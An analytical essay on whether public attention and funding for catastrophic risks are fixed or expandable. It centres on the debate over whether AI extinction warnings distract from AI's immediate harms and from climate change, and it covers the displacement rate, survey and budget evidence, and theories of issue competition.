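# Whether public attention and funding for catastrophic risks are fixed or expandable

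## What it means for attention or funding to be fixed

Catastrophic risks are risks of harm on the scale of a severe pandemic, a nuclear war or worse. The gravest, called existential risks, could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Governments, charities, newspapers and voters decide how much attention and money to give these risks alongside everything else they care about. If the total amount of attention or money is fixed, one risk can gain only when something else loses, but if the total can expand, several can gain together.

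Artificial intelligence has made this question heated. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) argues that warnings of extinction distract from job losses and the environmental damage of data centres, while *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one AI risk usually adds to concern about others rather than displacing it. The first argument is an example of the competing-priority objection, the claim that warning about one risk takes attention or money from others that deserve it more. This objection assumes that the resource is limited, and what that means depends on which resource is in question.

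### Attention, worry, rank and money

Attention, meaning what people, media and legislatures look at, is the most plainly limited of the things in dispute. A front page has room for a handful of stories, and a parliament has only so many sitting days. The number of problems a public forum can deal with at one time is usually called its carrying capacity. This limit does not determine which topics lose attention when another gains it. A newspaper that runs more stories about AI may cut stories about climate policy, or about house prices and football.

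Worry is different because nothing in arithmetic stops a person from worrying more about everything at once, so any limit on it has to come from psychology. The best-known proposal is the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis that people who worry more about one threat worry less about others. A rival hypothesis, affect generalisation, predicts that worry about one threat spills over to others. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* presents the two as competing predictions about the pandemic.

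Attention to a risk can also fall without worry about it falling. In *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tracked both in the United States, Italy and China during the COVID-19 pandemic. As attention to the virus and worry about it rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Whether the pandemic appears to have crowded out climate change therefore depends on whether one measures attention or worry.

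Attention can also be measured by rank, a cause's place in an ordering. Rankings are zero-sum by definition, since whatever one cause gains, the others together lose. If a thousand people each name the single most important issue, everyone who switches to unemployment switches away from something else. Grist's *Google searches for global warming go down when unemployment rises* (2010) reported that when a Californian county's unemployment rate rose, fewer of its residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue, and it attributed ranking results in general to the finite pool of worry. That explanation may be right, but a ranking cannot support it, because a resident who has just lost her job can change her answer even if she is as worried about the environment as she was last year.

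Over a short period, money is often the hardest limit. A ministry with an approved budget cannot start a new programme without dropping or delaying something. But governments can tax or borrow more, and a donor can give away money that would otherwise have gone on a holiday. Greater worry does not by itself increase funding. *Credible Threat*, a study of perceptions of coronavirus and climate change, found that people who saw a greater threat were also more supportive of government spending on research to reduce it. This is only a correlation with stated support, and a legislature still has to approve the money.

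Arguments easily shift from one of these to another. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write in quick succession that governments pass only a certain number of laws each year, that academics cannot consider every risk at once, and that funding has to go to the problems society identifies as priorities. Legislative time, researchers' time and money are separate limits, and there is no reason to expect them to loosen at the same speed. The essay then holds that making AI extinction a global priority "necessarily implies" diverting attention and resources from present AI problems. This is nearly true by definition for rank, since whatever enters near the top of a list pushes something else down. But a society can move an item up its list and pay for it by spending more overall, so whether money is diverted is an empirical question.

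### The displacement rate

A single number makes the disagreement easier to handle. The displacement rate is the amount other causes lose for each extra unit that one cause gains:

$$\text{displacement rate} = \frac{\text{loss to all other causes}}{\text{gain to the one cause}}$$

Suppose a campaign brings one cause an extra 100 million dollars. If the other causes lose nothing, the rate is 0 and total spending grows by the full 100 million. If they lose 40 million between them, the rate is 0.4 and the total grows by 60 million. If they lose 100 million, the rate is 1, the total is unchanged, and the situation is zero-sum.

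The rate can also be negative, when other causes gain as well. People call two such concerns complements. The rate exceeds 1 when other causes lose more than the favoured cause gains, which might happen if a campaign put some donors off giving altogether.

People who argue about distraction in public tend to talk as if the displacement rate must be either 0 or 1. A rate of something like 0.4 would be ordinary, and it would make both sides partly right. It would not settle the moral question, because the competing-priority objection is that the losing causes deserved the money more, and no displacement rate can establish that. Someone who thinks AI extinction is a fantasy will resent even a rate of 0.1, because that tenth of the money is taken from other causes and then wasted, while someone who thinks extinction is likely could accept a rate of 1.

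### Why both sides can cite the same budget

Suppose that in one year a group of funders spends 100 million dollars on preventing AI catastrophe and 900 million on all its other causes. Some years later, after a prominent campaign about AI, it spends 240 million and 960 million. A critic can correctly say that AI has reduced the other causes' share of the money, which fell from 90% to 80%, while a defender can point out that their combined funding rose by 60 million dollars.

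Share and amount answer different questions. A share is a kind of ranking in disguise: percentages have to add up to 100, so any cause that grows faster than the rest will appear to take from them. The same goes for media studies that report coverage as a percentage of all stories. Amounts have no such built-in result, and for a clinic or a research group that has to pay salaries the amount is usually what counts. (Inflation has to come out first. A budget that grows by 2% while prices grow by 5% has shrunk.)

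Comparing the amounts before and after the campaign is not enough either, because it leaves out the counterfactual, which is what the other causes would have received without the campaign. If funding for AI catastrophe would otherwise have stayed at 100 million, the campaign's gain is 140 million, and the displacement rate depends entirely on that counterfactual amount, which no accounts record.

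| What other causes would have received without the campaign | What they actually received | Effect of the campaign on them | Displacement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 million | 960 million | gain of 60 million | −0.43 |
| 960 million | 960 million | none | 0 |
| 1,030 million | 960 million | loss of 70 million | 0.5 |
| 1,100 million | 960 million | loss of 140 million | 1 |

The accounts are identical in every row. In the last row, the other causes would have received all the growth in the budget without the campaign, so the campaign left them with less than they would have had, even though their recorded funding rose every year.

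Outside events make it harder to estimate how much attention or funding older causes would have received without a new one. A popular new AI product may raise interest in every kind of AI risk at once, which can hide the attention that one risk takes from another. A recession can cut the budgets of older causes just as a new one grows, leading people to blame the new cause for losses that would have happened anyway.

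### A week, a budget year, a decade

The displacement rate also depends on the period measured. Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, examined whether major fundraising appeals "lift" total donations or "shift" them between charities and dates. Gifts to the charity behind the appeal rose and did not later fall below normal. Gifts to other charities also rose, but then dropped. The University of Bristol's *Why We Give to Charities and When* puts the initial rise for other charities at 10% immediately after a disaster appeal, and the Economics Observatory reports that the later fall brought the overall effect on them to zero. The displacement rate would therefore be negative if measured over only the first days, positive over only the later weeks, and about 0 over the whole period.

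Government funding changes more slowly. In a budget year with an agreed ceiling, more money for one agency generally means less for another, unless the legislature passes a supplemental appropriation, which is money outside the regular annual budget, often for an emergency. Over a decade the ceiling can change, but funding is not reliably more generous in the long run than in the short run. A programme that began on emergency money may later need a place in the regular budget, where it competes with programmes whose funding it did not initially affect.

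Attention is also harder to expand in the short run than over several years. A newspaper cannot enlarge tomorrow's front page, but over some years it can hire reporters for a new subject, and a parliament can set up a new committee.

### Which other causes?

So far, "other causes" has meant everything else combined. People who raise the objection usually have particular causes in mind as the losers, and these fall into two groups.

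One version, known as the distraction hypothesis, is that talk of existential risk from AI lowers concern or action about AI's immediate harms, meaning those it already causes or is about to cause, such as bias, fraud, deepfakes and job loss. The other version is that AI competes with separate causes for attention and resources. Richards and colleagues make both claims. They expect a focus on extinction to draw attention and resources away from privacy, biased decision-making and AI's effects on workers, and to distract from climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration crises.

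Even when the total is fixed, some of these claims can be true and others false. Take a newspaper with room for 100 stories a week. It used to run one story on AI catastrophe, three on AI's immediate harms and 96 on everything else. After a wave of warnings, it runs five on catastrophe, five on immediate harms and 90 on everything else. Catastrophe has gained four stories and the rest of the paper has lost a net four, so the overall displacement rate is 1, as it must be with a fixed total. But immediate harms gained two stories, so the distraction hypothesis is false in this newspaper. The worry about climate or pandemics may well be true, depending on which six stories the editor dropped.

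Related topics might gain attention and funding together. An editor who has hired an AI reporter will want more AI stories, and some policies address both current harms and existential risk. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that regulating current harms may also reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe. It is about as plausible that related topics compete, because two AI problems may need the same specialists, committee and grant programme, whereas a malaria charity needs none of these. Swoboda and colleagues find the distraction argument largely unsupported but grant that there may be some trade-offs. For example, cleaning bias and toxicity out of training data might be a priority on one view of AI risk and look ineffective on another.

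Some of what people call distraction does not divert attention or funding. Richards and colleagues worry that limits on the open release of AI models, meant to stop a system escaping human control, could handicap efforts to make AI transparent or to prevent monopolies. This harm would come from the restrictions themselves rather than from any loss of money or time, so a larger budget would not fix it.

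### What each kind of evidence can reach

Experiments handle the counterfactual best because they have a control group. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed some participants headlines about existential risk and compared them with others who saw no headlines. Participants mainly rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are and how large the impact would be. They rated existential and immediate risks separately, so raising one score did not require lowering another. However, these ratings measure individuals' survey responses, not news space, laws or grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the result as evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis at the level of individuals, but leaves open what happens to institutional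 agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Repeated surveys and media records cover real crises over months or years, which an experiment that shows people a few headlines cannot reproduce. But these surveys and records have no control group. A pandemic changes people's incomes, daily habits and news all at once, and any of these changes could reduce concern about something else. Survey results also depend heavily on the wording. If a survey asks people to pick one top issue, a rise in the share who pick one issue must lower the share who pick others, even if people are as worried about those as before.

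Donation records track money people actually gave, and with enough donors and weeks of data, a researcher can estimate how much people would have given without an appeal. But households decide on gifts under different rules from a finance ministry, and disaster appeals are short, whereas a warning about AI may go on for years.

The remaining evidence, the budget histories of governments and large funders, bears most directly on the objection and is the hardest to interpret. These histories show who received what, but a historian has to infer what would have happened otherwise from earlier trends, comparisons with similar programmes, or the legislative record. That record sometimes shows an offset, meaning a cut or new revenue required to pay for the new spending. A named cut documents the displacement, but even when the legislature names none, another programme may have lost an increase it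 would otherwise have received.

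## The objection that AI risk warnings crowd out other problems

The objection that warnings about AI risk crowd out other problems became a standard reply to them in the summer of 2023. That May, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could criticise the industry freely. The same month, executives, academics and politicians signed a statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, on the risk of extinction from AI. By June, critics were arguing that such warnings were themselves harmful.

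### The objection in 2023 and 2024

The journal *Nature* took this line in an editorial that June. As Swoboda and colleagues summarise it, the editorial argued that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other for AI, which brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic war fought with AI weapons more likely. It also argued that such talk lets a small circle of technology executives dominate the debate about rules. The complaint about the race does not depend on a fixed total of attention, since a race would be just as dangerous if the total grew. The complaint about executives comes closer to depending on one, because a hearing has room for only a limited number of people.

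Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist known for her research on bias in AI, was blunter that month at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology. She called the extinction story a diversion by the same people who were investing heavily in AI companies.

Richards and colleagues proposed a mechanism for this crowding out in the magazine *Noema* in July. They asked why people couldn't agree to prioritize both extinction and immediate harms, since those who want the first treated as a priority usually want the same for the second. They answered that attention is limited, as money is. They suggested that this limit may be part of how human intelligence makes sense of the world, in which case effort alone cannot remove it. People also take cues from each other about what to pay attention to, so public attention gathers on the same few subjects. A warning that catches on therefore draws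 many people's attention away from other causes, including climate change.

Copying is the best causal explanation in the early debate, but it is incomplete. It explains why many people start paying attention to the same subject, but not which subjects lose attention as a result. People drawn to AI in this way may also notice biased hiring software.

Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, applied the objection to legislatures that October, arguing that ranking hypothetical existential harms above existing ones shifts money and lawmakers' attention away from people AI is already hurting. Her version is harder to dismiss than the general one because the same few committees and advisers handle almost everything a legislature does about AI. If they spend time on superintelligence, they are quite likely to have less time for issues such as facial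 recognition.

People in industry and academia also objected. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, criticised the focus on existential risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In April 2024, Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told the Spanish newspaper *El País* that the idea of existential threats "only takes the focus away from things that are really important right now".

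### The revival of 2026

Critics made the argument again in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at the company, agreed and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. His post had 37 million views when *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) reproduced it. The Los Angeles Times complained that almost every news website and cable show had taken up the story and that politicians were rushing to propose laws.

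Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, thinks that a decade of warnings about AI doom has made things worse. In his view, each new warning persuades venture capitalists that the technology must be powerful, so they invest billions more in AI companies, and the resulting concentration of wealth and power is itself dangerous. He also thinks that people who warn of doom have raised close to a billion dollars, perhaps more, without producing a working solution to the problem they describe. Much of this is separate from the claim that warnings crowd out other problems, because if Marcus is right about the investors, the warnings do harm even if no other cause loses attention or money.

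The science writer Ball (2026) is closer to the distraction hypothesis in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*. He lists fraud, AI-generated child sexual abuse material, copyright violation and political deepfakes as dangers that need urgent legislation, and cites the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe's point that claims about existential threats may create a "convenient smokescreen" for them. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in October, Ball argues that the industry has been allowed to set the terms of debate, and that journalists treat people who build AI as authorities on how societies collapse.

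Gebru also renewed her criticism, arguing that politicians now legislate from company press releases, according to *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA*, published by the Argentine news site MDZ. She says the gap between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps shrinking, which leads to badly drafted law. This complaint concerns the quality of attention, which a longer legislative session might improve. She later told CNN that talk of autonomous machines and geopolitical rivalry leaves algorithmic discrimination, opaque decisions and concentrated power in the background, according to Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue*. Here she blames both extinction warnings and competition between the United States and China, so measuring only how much attention immediate harms had lost would not show which was responsible.

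Climate campaigners also raised this objection. In January the climate writer Prideaux, in *CLIMATE BURNS LOUDER THAN AI*, described friends who had lived through a wildfire together and now thought AI was the thing to fear. Prideaux wrote that to treat AI as the biggest threat is to be "distracted by a scarecrow while the real inferno devours the field". In September the journalist Chico Harlan reported that climate advocates were competing with AI for limited political attention. His article, which appeared in Arabic as *هل تفوّق الذكاء الاصطناعي على التغير المناخي في تهديد البشرية بالفناء؟* ("Has AI overtaken climate change in threatening humanity with annihilation?"), quotes Leah Stokes, a professor of environmental policy, who had written that AI was taking up all our attention while climate change was already killing people.

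Harlan also gives an example that shows how hard it is to tell whether AI has displaced another issue. Xi Jinping and Donald Trump were about to meet in Washington, and observers expected them to discuss AI safety but probably not climate change. Trump calls climate change a hoax, so it would very likely have been missing from the agenda even if nobody had ever warned about AI. The omission could still be mistaken for a clear case of displacement, because a summit between two presidents has a short agenda.

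### The argument premise by premise

Critics mostly made the objection in interviews and opinion pieces, where nobody spells out premises. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed it from such sources as a formal argument. It runs as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects: it increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation; it leads AI companies to steer public discussion towards future risks; and it leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
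2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from those harms.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts both premises must accept the conclusion. Swoboda and colleagues test the first premise by asking whether each effect occurs, whether the warnings cause it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms.

| Claimed effect | Does it occur? | Do the warnings cause it? | Would it distract? |
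|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI nearly octupled from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT more simply explains both the money and the worry | Not shown. Investment could support work on present and future problems |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. Academics, politicians and civil society groups speak too | Probably not. Executives owe their prominence to existing power and money | Lobbying for self-regulation could, but the warnings strengthen the case for regulation |
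| Companies steer discussion towards future risks | Limited evidence | Doubtful. Companies seem to use other strategies | Possibly, if the talk is very abstract and plays down present harms |
| Politicians legislate for future AI | Recent laws suggest otherwise | The evidence points the other way | In principle |

Some of the examples behind these verdicts are stronger than others. On executives, Swoboda and colleagues rightly observe that tobacco and energy companies dominated policy debates for decades by playing risks down, so industry influence does not depend on doomsday talk. On companies' framing, they cite Google's chief executive, who called biased images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from alerting regulators to safety risks. These cases show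 companies responding to embarrassment and suppressing criticism, but they do not rule out that the same companies also like to talk about the distant future.

The evidence on politicians comes mostly from the United States in 2023 and 2024. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job displacement. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk from the largest models. Swoboda and colleagues take the veto as a sign that catastrophic risk had not captured politics. They are right about which laws exist, but California's lawmakers had already devoted hearings, staff time and votes to the vetoed bill, and this is the legislative attention Buolamwini said the warnings would use up. Enough attention remained to pass the deepfake bills, but nobody knows what else might have passed.

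The other premise, that the four effects would amount to distraction, fares worse. Swoboda and colleagues reply that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, and that a risk as large as extinction invites people to consider many routes to it, some of which run through present problems. They also defend the British summit's emphasis on existential risk, since international meetings naturally take up global problems: a climate summit concentrates on warming and leaves habitat loss and air pollution to others. Hence their verdict that the argument is largely unsupported. (One of the team, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk from AI. That does not affect the logic, but readers who suspect motives on one side will want to know them on the other.)

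A larger gap in the reconstruction is that it omits the mechanism Richards and colleagues proposed, in which people have limited attention and copy each other in what they attend to. The four effects it lists are all indirect, working through investors, executives, companies and the subjects politicians choose. A critic could give up all four and still hold that the warnings crowd out other problems.

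### The premise that critics leave unstated

The objection requires a high displacement rate between AI catastrophe and the particular causes the critic cares about, not just a high rate overall. Most versions omit this requirement. How high the rate for those causes must be depends on how much good attention or money does in each place.

Suppose the warnings bring AI catastrophe one extra unit of money, and some other cause, $X$, loses $d_X$ units as a result. Let $v_X$ be the good that a unit does when people spend it on $X$, and $v_{AI}$ the good it does when they spend it on preventing AI catastrophe. If nothing else changes, the warnings do more harm than good when

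$$\sum_X d_X\, v_X > v_{AI}$$

where the sum runs over every cause that loses. Adding up the $d_X$ alone gives the ordinary displacement rate.

A climate campaigner might think that a dollar does five times as much good on climate change as on AI catastrophe. If only climate loses funding, the objection succeeds once climate loses more than 20 cents for each dollar that AI catastrophe gains. But even if the total is fixed, climate loses only two cents per dollar when the loss falls evenly on fifty subjects, most of them related to sport, celebrities and house prices. That loss alone would outweigh the gain only if a dollar did more than fifty times as much good on climate.

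Proving that attention is finite therefore falls well short of proving that AI risk warnings crowd out other problems. The objection is most plausible where AI problems share a committee or a grant programme, because most of the attention or funding lost there could come from work on immediate harms. Climate change competes with AI in fewer places, though Harlan's meeting of presidents is one of them.

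The formula is crude. It ignores that $v_X$ and $v_{AI}$ change as money moves, since the first million dollars for a neglected problem usually does more good than the hundredth. It also leaves out harms like those Marcus describes, where a warning enriches the companies it is about. One could count those harms by making $v_{AI}$ negative, and then the displacement rate would hardly matter.

### Displacement, motive and merit

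Critics who say that AI risk warnings displace other concerns often add that companies want this to happen, or that the risk is too small to deserve any attention. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true when the others are false.

The claim about the companies' motives spreads most easily. Marx's headline, *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, makes that claim and adds that the companies are doing it to fill their pockets. Yet several of the fiercest critics reject it. Ball thinks that Coxon and Hubinger were acting in good faith, and he cites Stilgoe's point that the smokescreen may arise "whether intentionally or not". Marcus sees good reason to believe that people at some of the companies really do fear what they are building. If so, their warnings can distract from other problems without anyone intending it.

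Swoboda and colleagues call using AI risk warnings as a distraction a risky strategy for a company, because a public that fears AI is likely to ask for more regulation now. The politicians whom the Los Angeles Times mocked in September 2026 for rushing to rein in AI research were doing roughly that. People who dismiss the warnings may have self-interested motives too. Clegg and Gomez spoke for companies that build large models, which have reason to dislike rules aimed at those models. If self-interest discredits a warning about extinction, it should also discredit an executive's claim that extinction is a distraction. It would be better to judge both claims on the evidence.

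Jerry Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, argues most plainly that AI extinction risk does not merit the attention it gets. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won’t Kill Us All*, he told Mounk that it is "a made-up risk" popularised by science fiction, and that he would rank it with an alien landing. He considers biological warfare and possibly nuclear war real existential risks. The AI researcher Sara Hooker also does not find extinction by AI credible, and asks why the debate centres on "this one future event" when misinformation is already here, according to NDTV's *Extinction Not A Credible Risk*.

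Kaplan could be right even if the displacement rate were 0. People would then be wasting their spare time on a fantasy, but other causes would lose nothing. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Harlan that AI poses a greater risk of ending humanity than climate change does. If he is right, Stokes may still be correct that AI is taking attention from the climate, but the shift could be justified despite the real loss to climate campaigners.

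Prideaux's later essay makes a stronger complaint because it is about merit more than attention. In *THE CATASTROPHE WE PREFER TO IMAGINE*, published in October, Prideaux (2026) examined a survey of 272 AI experts that people were sharing as a 10% forecast of human extinction. The survey had asked about "catastrophic outcomes", which it defined as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses before 2030, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. Prideaux points out that climate damage already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars and nobody calls it an apocalypse. The essay accuses the public of a double standard, accepting expert guesses about AI after demanding decades of proof from climate scientists. Increasing the total amount of attention would not answer that complaint.

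### How low should the bar be?

People who defend the warnings often answer the claim about merit by saying that even an unlikely risk can be worth taking seriously. Homeowners insure against fires they do not expect. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive amounts, in expectation, to about 80 million deaths. On this view, a critic has to show that extinction is extremely improbable, not just unlikely. Even the RAND researchers whom the Los Angeles Times cited in support of the sceptical side concede that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

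A critic can fairly answer that if a risk deserves attention merely because it can't be ruled out, almost anything qualifies. Kaplan cannot rule out aliens either, and an argument that works for every imaginable catastrophe doesn't help us choose among them. Evidence about the probability would set AI apart, but sceptics are scathing about the estimates. Ball thinks Hubinger's 10% has no basis. Michael Vermeer, one of the RAND researchers, calls such figures prophecies because they rest on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. Still, Hinton, who helped invent the technology, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Kaplan's comparison with aliens requires putting the chance near zero, which takes great confidence when people who know so much about AI disagree so widely.

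The other answer is that meeting the threshold shows that a risk deserves some attention, but not how much. Climate change meets any threshold that AI does. Prideaux grants that AI carries some risk, so the argument about low thresholds doesn't address her position. It works against Kaplan but doesn't answer Stokes's complaint.

### Do worries add up?

Another reply is that learning about one AI risk seldom makes the others look safer, so people who come to fear extinction will usually fear fraud and job loss at least as much as before. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that this holds for the concerns people report in surveys. Some remedies also help with both extinction risk and these other harms, so campaigners on each might form a coalition stronger than either group alone.

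In *A human environmentalism*, the climate activist Bill McKibben still calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat the world has faced, but he also takes seriously the chance that AI will kill most or all of humanity. He discusses that risk alongside the jobs AI may destroy and the pollution and electricity demand of its data centres. These worries support each other because data centres use clean power that the world needs to replace fossil fuels, so a reader who starts with either problem can come to worry about the other.

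But McKibben also opened the essay by calling it a digression and promising to return soon to climate and energy news. A critic can accept that his worry about AI adds to his worry about climate and still object that AI took up an edition of his newsletter that would otherwise have covered climate. Over a year, climate might still have gained attention if the essay brought in readers who stayed for the climate coverage, but one edition isn't enough to tell.

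Critics can also object that resources are limited. Even people who think the worries are complements usually admit that someone with a limited budget for reducing harm has to choose, and that some quick fixes for today's systems would not work on far more capable ones. A specialist who works for five years on making chatbots less biased is not using that time to work on keeping superintelligent systems under control. The claim that the worries are complements is therefore more convincing about what people fear than about what specialists work on. It is also more convincing within AI than between AI and pandemics, where the two worries share fewer remedies and most of the overlap that makes a coalition attractive is missing.

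### Is the dispute really about the size of the risk?

The argument about distraction arguably obscures the main disagreement, which is about how likely and how bad an AI catastrophe would be. Critics object to warnings about extinction because they think the risk is speculative or unreal, not because it lies in the future. Those who issue the warnings are not favoring the future over the present either, since many expect the danger within years. If both sides agreed on the likelihood and severity, they would mostly agree on how much attention the risk should get, and nobody would care much where the attention came from.

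The inequality above supports this at the extremes. Much of the public dispute is between people who think extinction from AI is a fantasy and people who think it is likely, and a better estimate of the displacement rate would not change either group's view.

Many people are in between, though. Someone who thinks that preventing AI catastrophe deserves some money, but that a dollar does three times as much good against pandemics, needs to know how much pandemic work loses for each dollar that AI work gains. The warnings are worth having if the loss is 10 cents, but not if it is 50. People who agree on the size of the risks could still disagree about whether the warnings are worth having, because how much good a dollar does also depends on how neglected a problem is and whether anyone knows how to reduce it.

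A critic can also argue that governments have to divide their time and money now, while experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by factors of a thousand or more. Vermeer may well be right that no available test will resolve that disagreement. Displacement is also hard to measure, but it at least leaves traces in newspaper archives, legislative votes and charity accounts.

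## Theories of why attention is limited

Critics who say that AI warnings crowd out other problems are drawing on the idea that attention is scarce, which social scientists have studied since at least the early 1970s. Theories differ on whether the limit comes from the public's patience, the size of newspapers and legislatures, or the individual mind. The source of the limit affects how much a wave of warnings would take away from other causes, and for how long.

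### How the public loses interest

Two years after the first Earth Day, with Americans alarmed about pollution, the economist Anthony Downs asked in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) how long the alarm would last. He argued that what the public sees as a crisis depends less on real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest followed by boredom. This issue-attention cycle has five stages:

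1. The problem exists, and may already be serious, but only experts and interest groups are worried about it.
2. A dramatic event alarms the public, which is also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. People realise that a solution would cost a lot of money and require some groups to give up benefits.
4. Interest declines as people become discouraged, threatened or bored. By now some other issue is usually reaching its own moment of alarm.
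5. The problem enters a long limbo, with occasional revivals of interest. Agencies and programmes that governments created during the excitement usually survive.

Issues compete only at the fourth stage of Downs's issue-attention cycle, when the public is already losing interest in the older one. If AI took over the headlines just as people were tiring of climate change, climate campaigners would naturally blame AI for the decline. On Downs's account, most of that attention would have faded anyway, so AI would have displaced little of it.

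Downs thought only some problems go through the cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority much more than the majority, arise from arrangements that benefit powerful people, and soon stop being exciting. Several of AI's immediate harms fit this description well. Biased hiring software, for example, hurts some applicants while saving employers money, and most people never encounter its effects directly. The public might therefore lose interest in it even if nobody mentioned extinction.

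A cause can also keep some of its gains after it loses attention. Peters and Hogwood (1985) tested the issue-attention cycle against records of American government organisations and found that organisational activity in a policy area usually peaked during the period of greatest public concern or just after it. A cause that has an agency by then can survive the loss of public interest fairly well. A rival's campaign could therefore do lasting damage if it arrives before the older cause has obtained its agency.

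### Competition for places

Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, attribute the limit to institutions. In their public arenas model, problems compete for attention in newspapers, legislatures, courts and other forums. Each forum has its own carrying capacity, and editors or committee chairs choose which problems fill it, preferring dramatic ones. According to a later summary of the model, quoted in Hudson's *Celebrity status*, a few problems become celebrities, a larger number keep some attention through the work of professionals and activists, and most remain on the margins.

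Attention in one arena also generates attention in others. A hearing gives reporters a story, and the story gives another committee a reason to hold a hearing. This resembles the copying that Richards and colleagues blamed for crowding out, but the public arenas model also helps explain which problems lose attention. When a dramatic new problem arrives, the most likely to be displaced are those that barely held a place, have become repetitive, or have few organised supporters. Within one full arena the overall displacement rate is 1, but these weak problems account for far more of the loss than celebrity problems do.

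In this model, rival definitions of the same problem compete for attention, as separate problems do, so closely related risks can compete with each other. An editor who wants one AI story a day has to choose between a story about extinction and one about deepfakes. The displacement rate between them could be close to 1 even if AI coverage as a whole takes little from other subjects. However, a problem needs fresh drama to stay in the news. After repeated warnings about extinction, deepfakes may be the more interesting story, and the extinction coverage may be the reason the newspaper runs a daily AI story at all. The two risks could therefore compete for coverage within a month but increase each other's coverage over a year.

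Hilgartner and Bosk also describe a limit on individuals. People deal first with problems that affect them directly, and may have little "surplus compassion" left for anyone else's. This suggests that telling readers AI will take their jobs might draw more concern away from refugees or malaria patients than warning them about extinction would, if job loss seems personal and extinction seems abstract.

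### A model of competing issues

In *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, the communication scholar Zhu (1992) expressed competition among issues as an equation. He started with the physical limits of news outlets. An American network newscast then ran for about 22 minutes without commercials, enough for 12 to 15 stories, and *The New York Times* regularly put seven or eight on its front page. Cable channels and newsletters added to the volume of news, but Zhu saw little evidence that they increased the number of issues. He considered the public's own capacity the most fundamental limit. Even when pollsters let people name as many important issues as they liked, they named no more than four or five on average.

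Let $P$ be the share of the public that names one issue, say AI, as the country's most important problem, and $M$ the amount of news about it. For each rival issue $i$, let $Q_i$ be the share that names the rival and $N_i$ the amount of news about the rival. Zhu's model for the change in $P$ from one week to the next is

$$\Delta P_t = b\sum_i M_{t-1}Q_{i,t-1} - c\sum_i N_{i,t-1}P_{t-1}$$

The first sum represents people who shift their attention from rival issues to AI because of news about AI, and the second represents people who shift from AI to rival issues because of news about those issues. The researcher estimates $b$ and $c$ from data to measure how strongly coverage causes each shift.

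The model multiplies coverage by the number of people available to win over, so popular issues can lose the most people. Suppose 30% of the public names the economy, 3% names climate change, and news about AI is equally persuasive to both groups. The economy then loses ten times as many people as climate change does. Climate campaigners would bear only a small part of the total loss, though they could still lose the same proportion of their supporters as the economy does.

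Zhu tested the model on the federal budget deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990, using 16 national polls and counts of stories in *The New York Times* and on three television networks. War news drew public concern away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allied military build-up intensified. Deficit news drew concern away from the war around the government shutdown in October.

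News about the deficit or the war instead increased concern about the recession, which Zhu attributed to reporters speculating about damage to the economy. News about the recession appeared to reduce concern about the deficit and the war, but neither effect was statistically significant. Zhu counted four of the six relationships as competitive and called competition the norm. But two of those four were the insignificant ones, so the test found two clear cases of competition and two clear cases in which news about one issue increased concern about another.

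The study's design also favours finding competition between issues. Zhu assumed that people moved only among these three issues, which made up about 40% of poll answers, and he filled the gaps between polls with straight lines. More importantly, the polls asked for the most important problem, and rankings are zero-sum by definition. Still, the recession result shows that coverage of one issue can raise concern about another when reporters connect them. An article about runaway AI that also discusses jobs might raise concern about unemployment in the same way.

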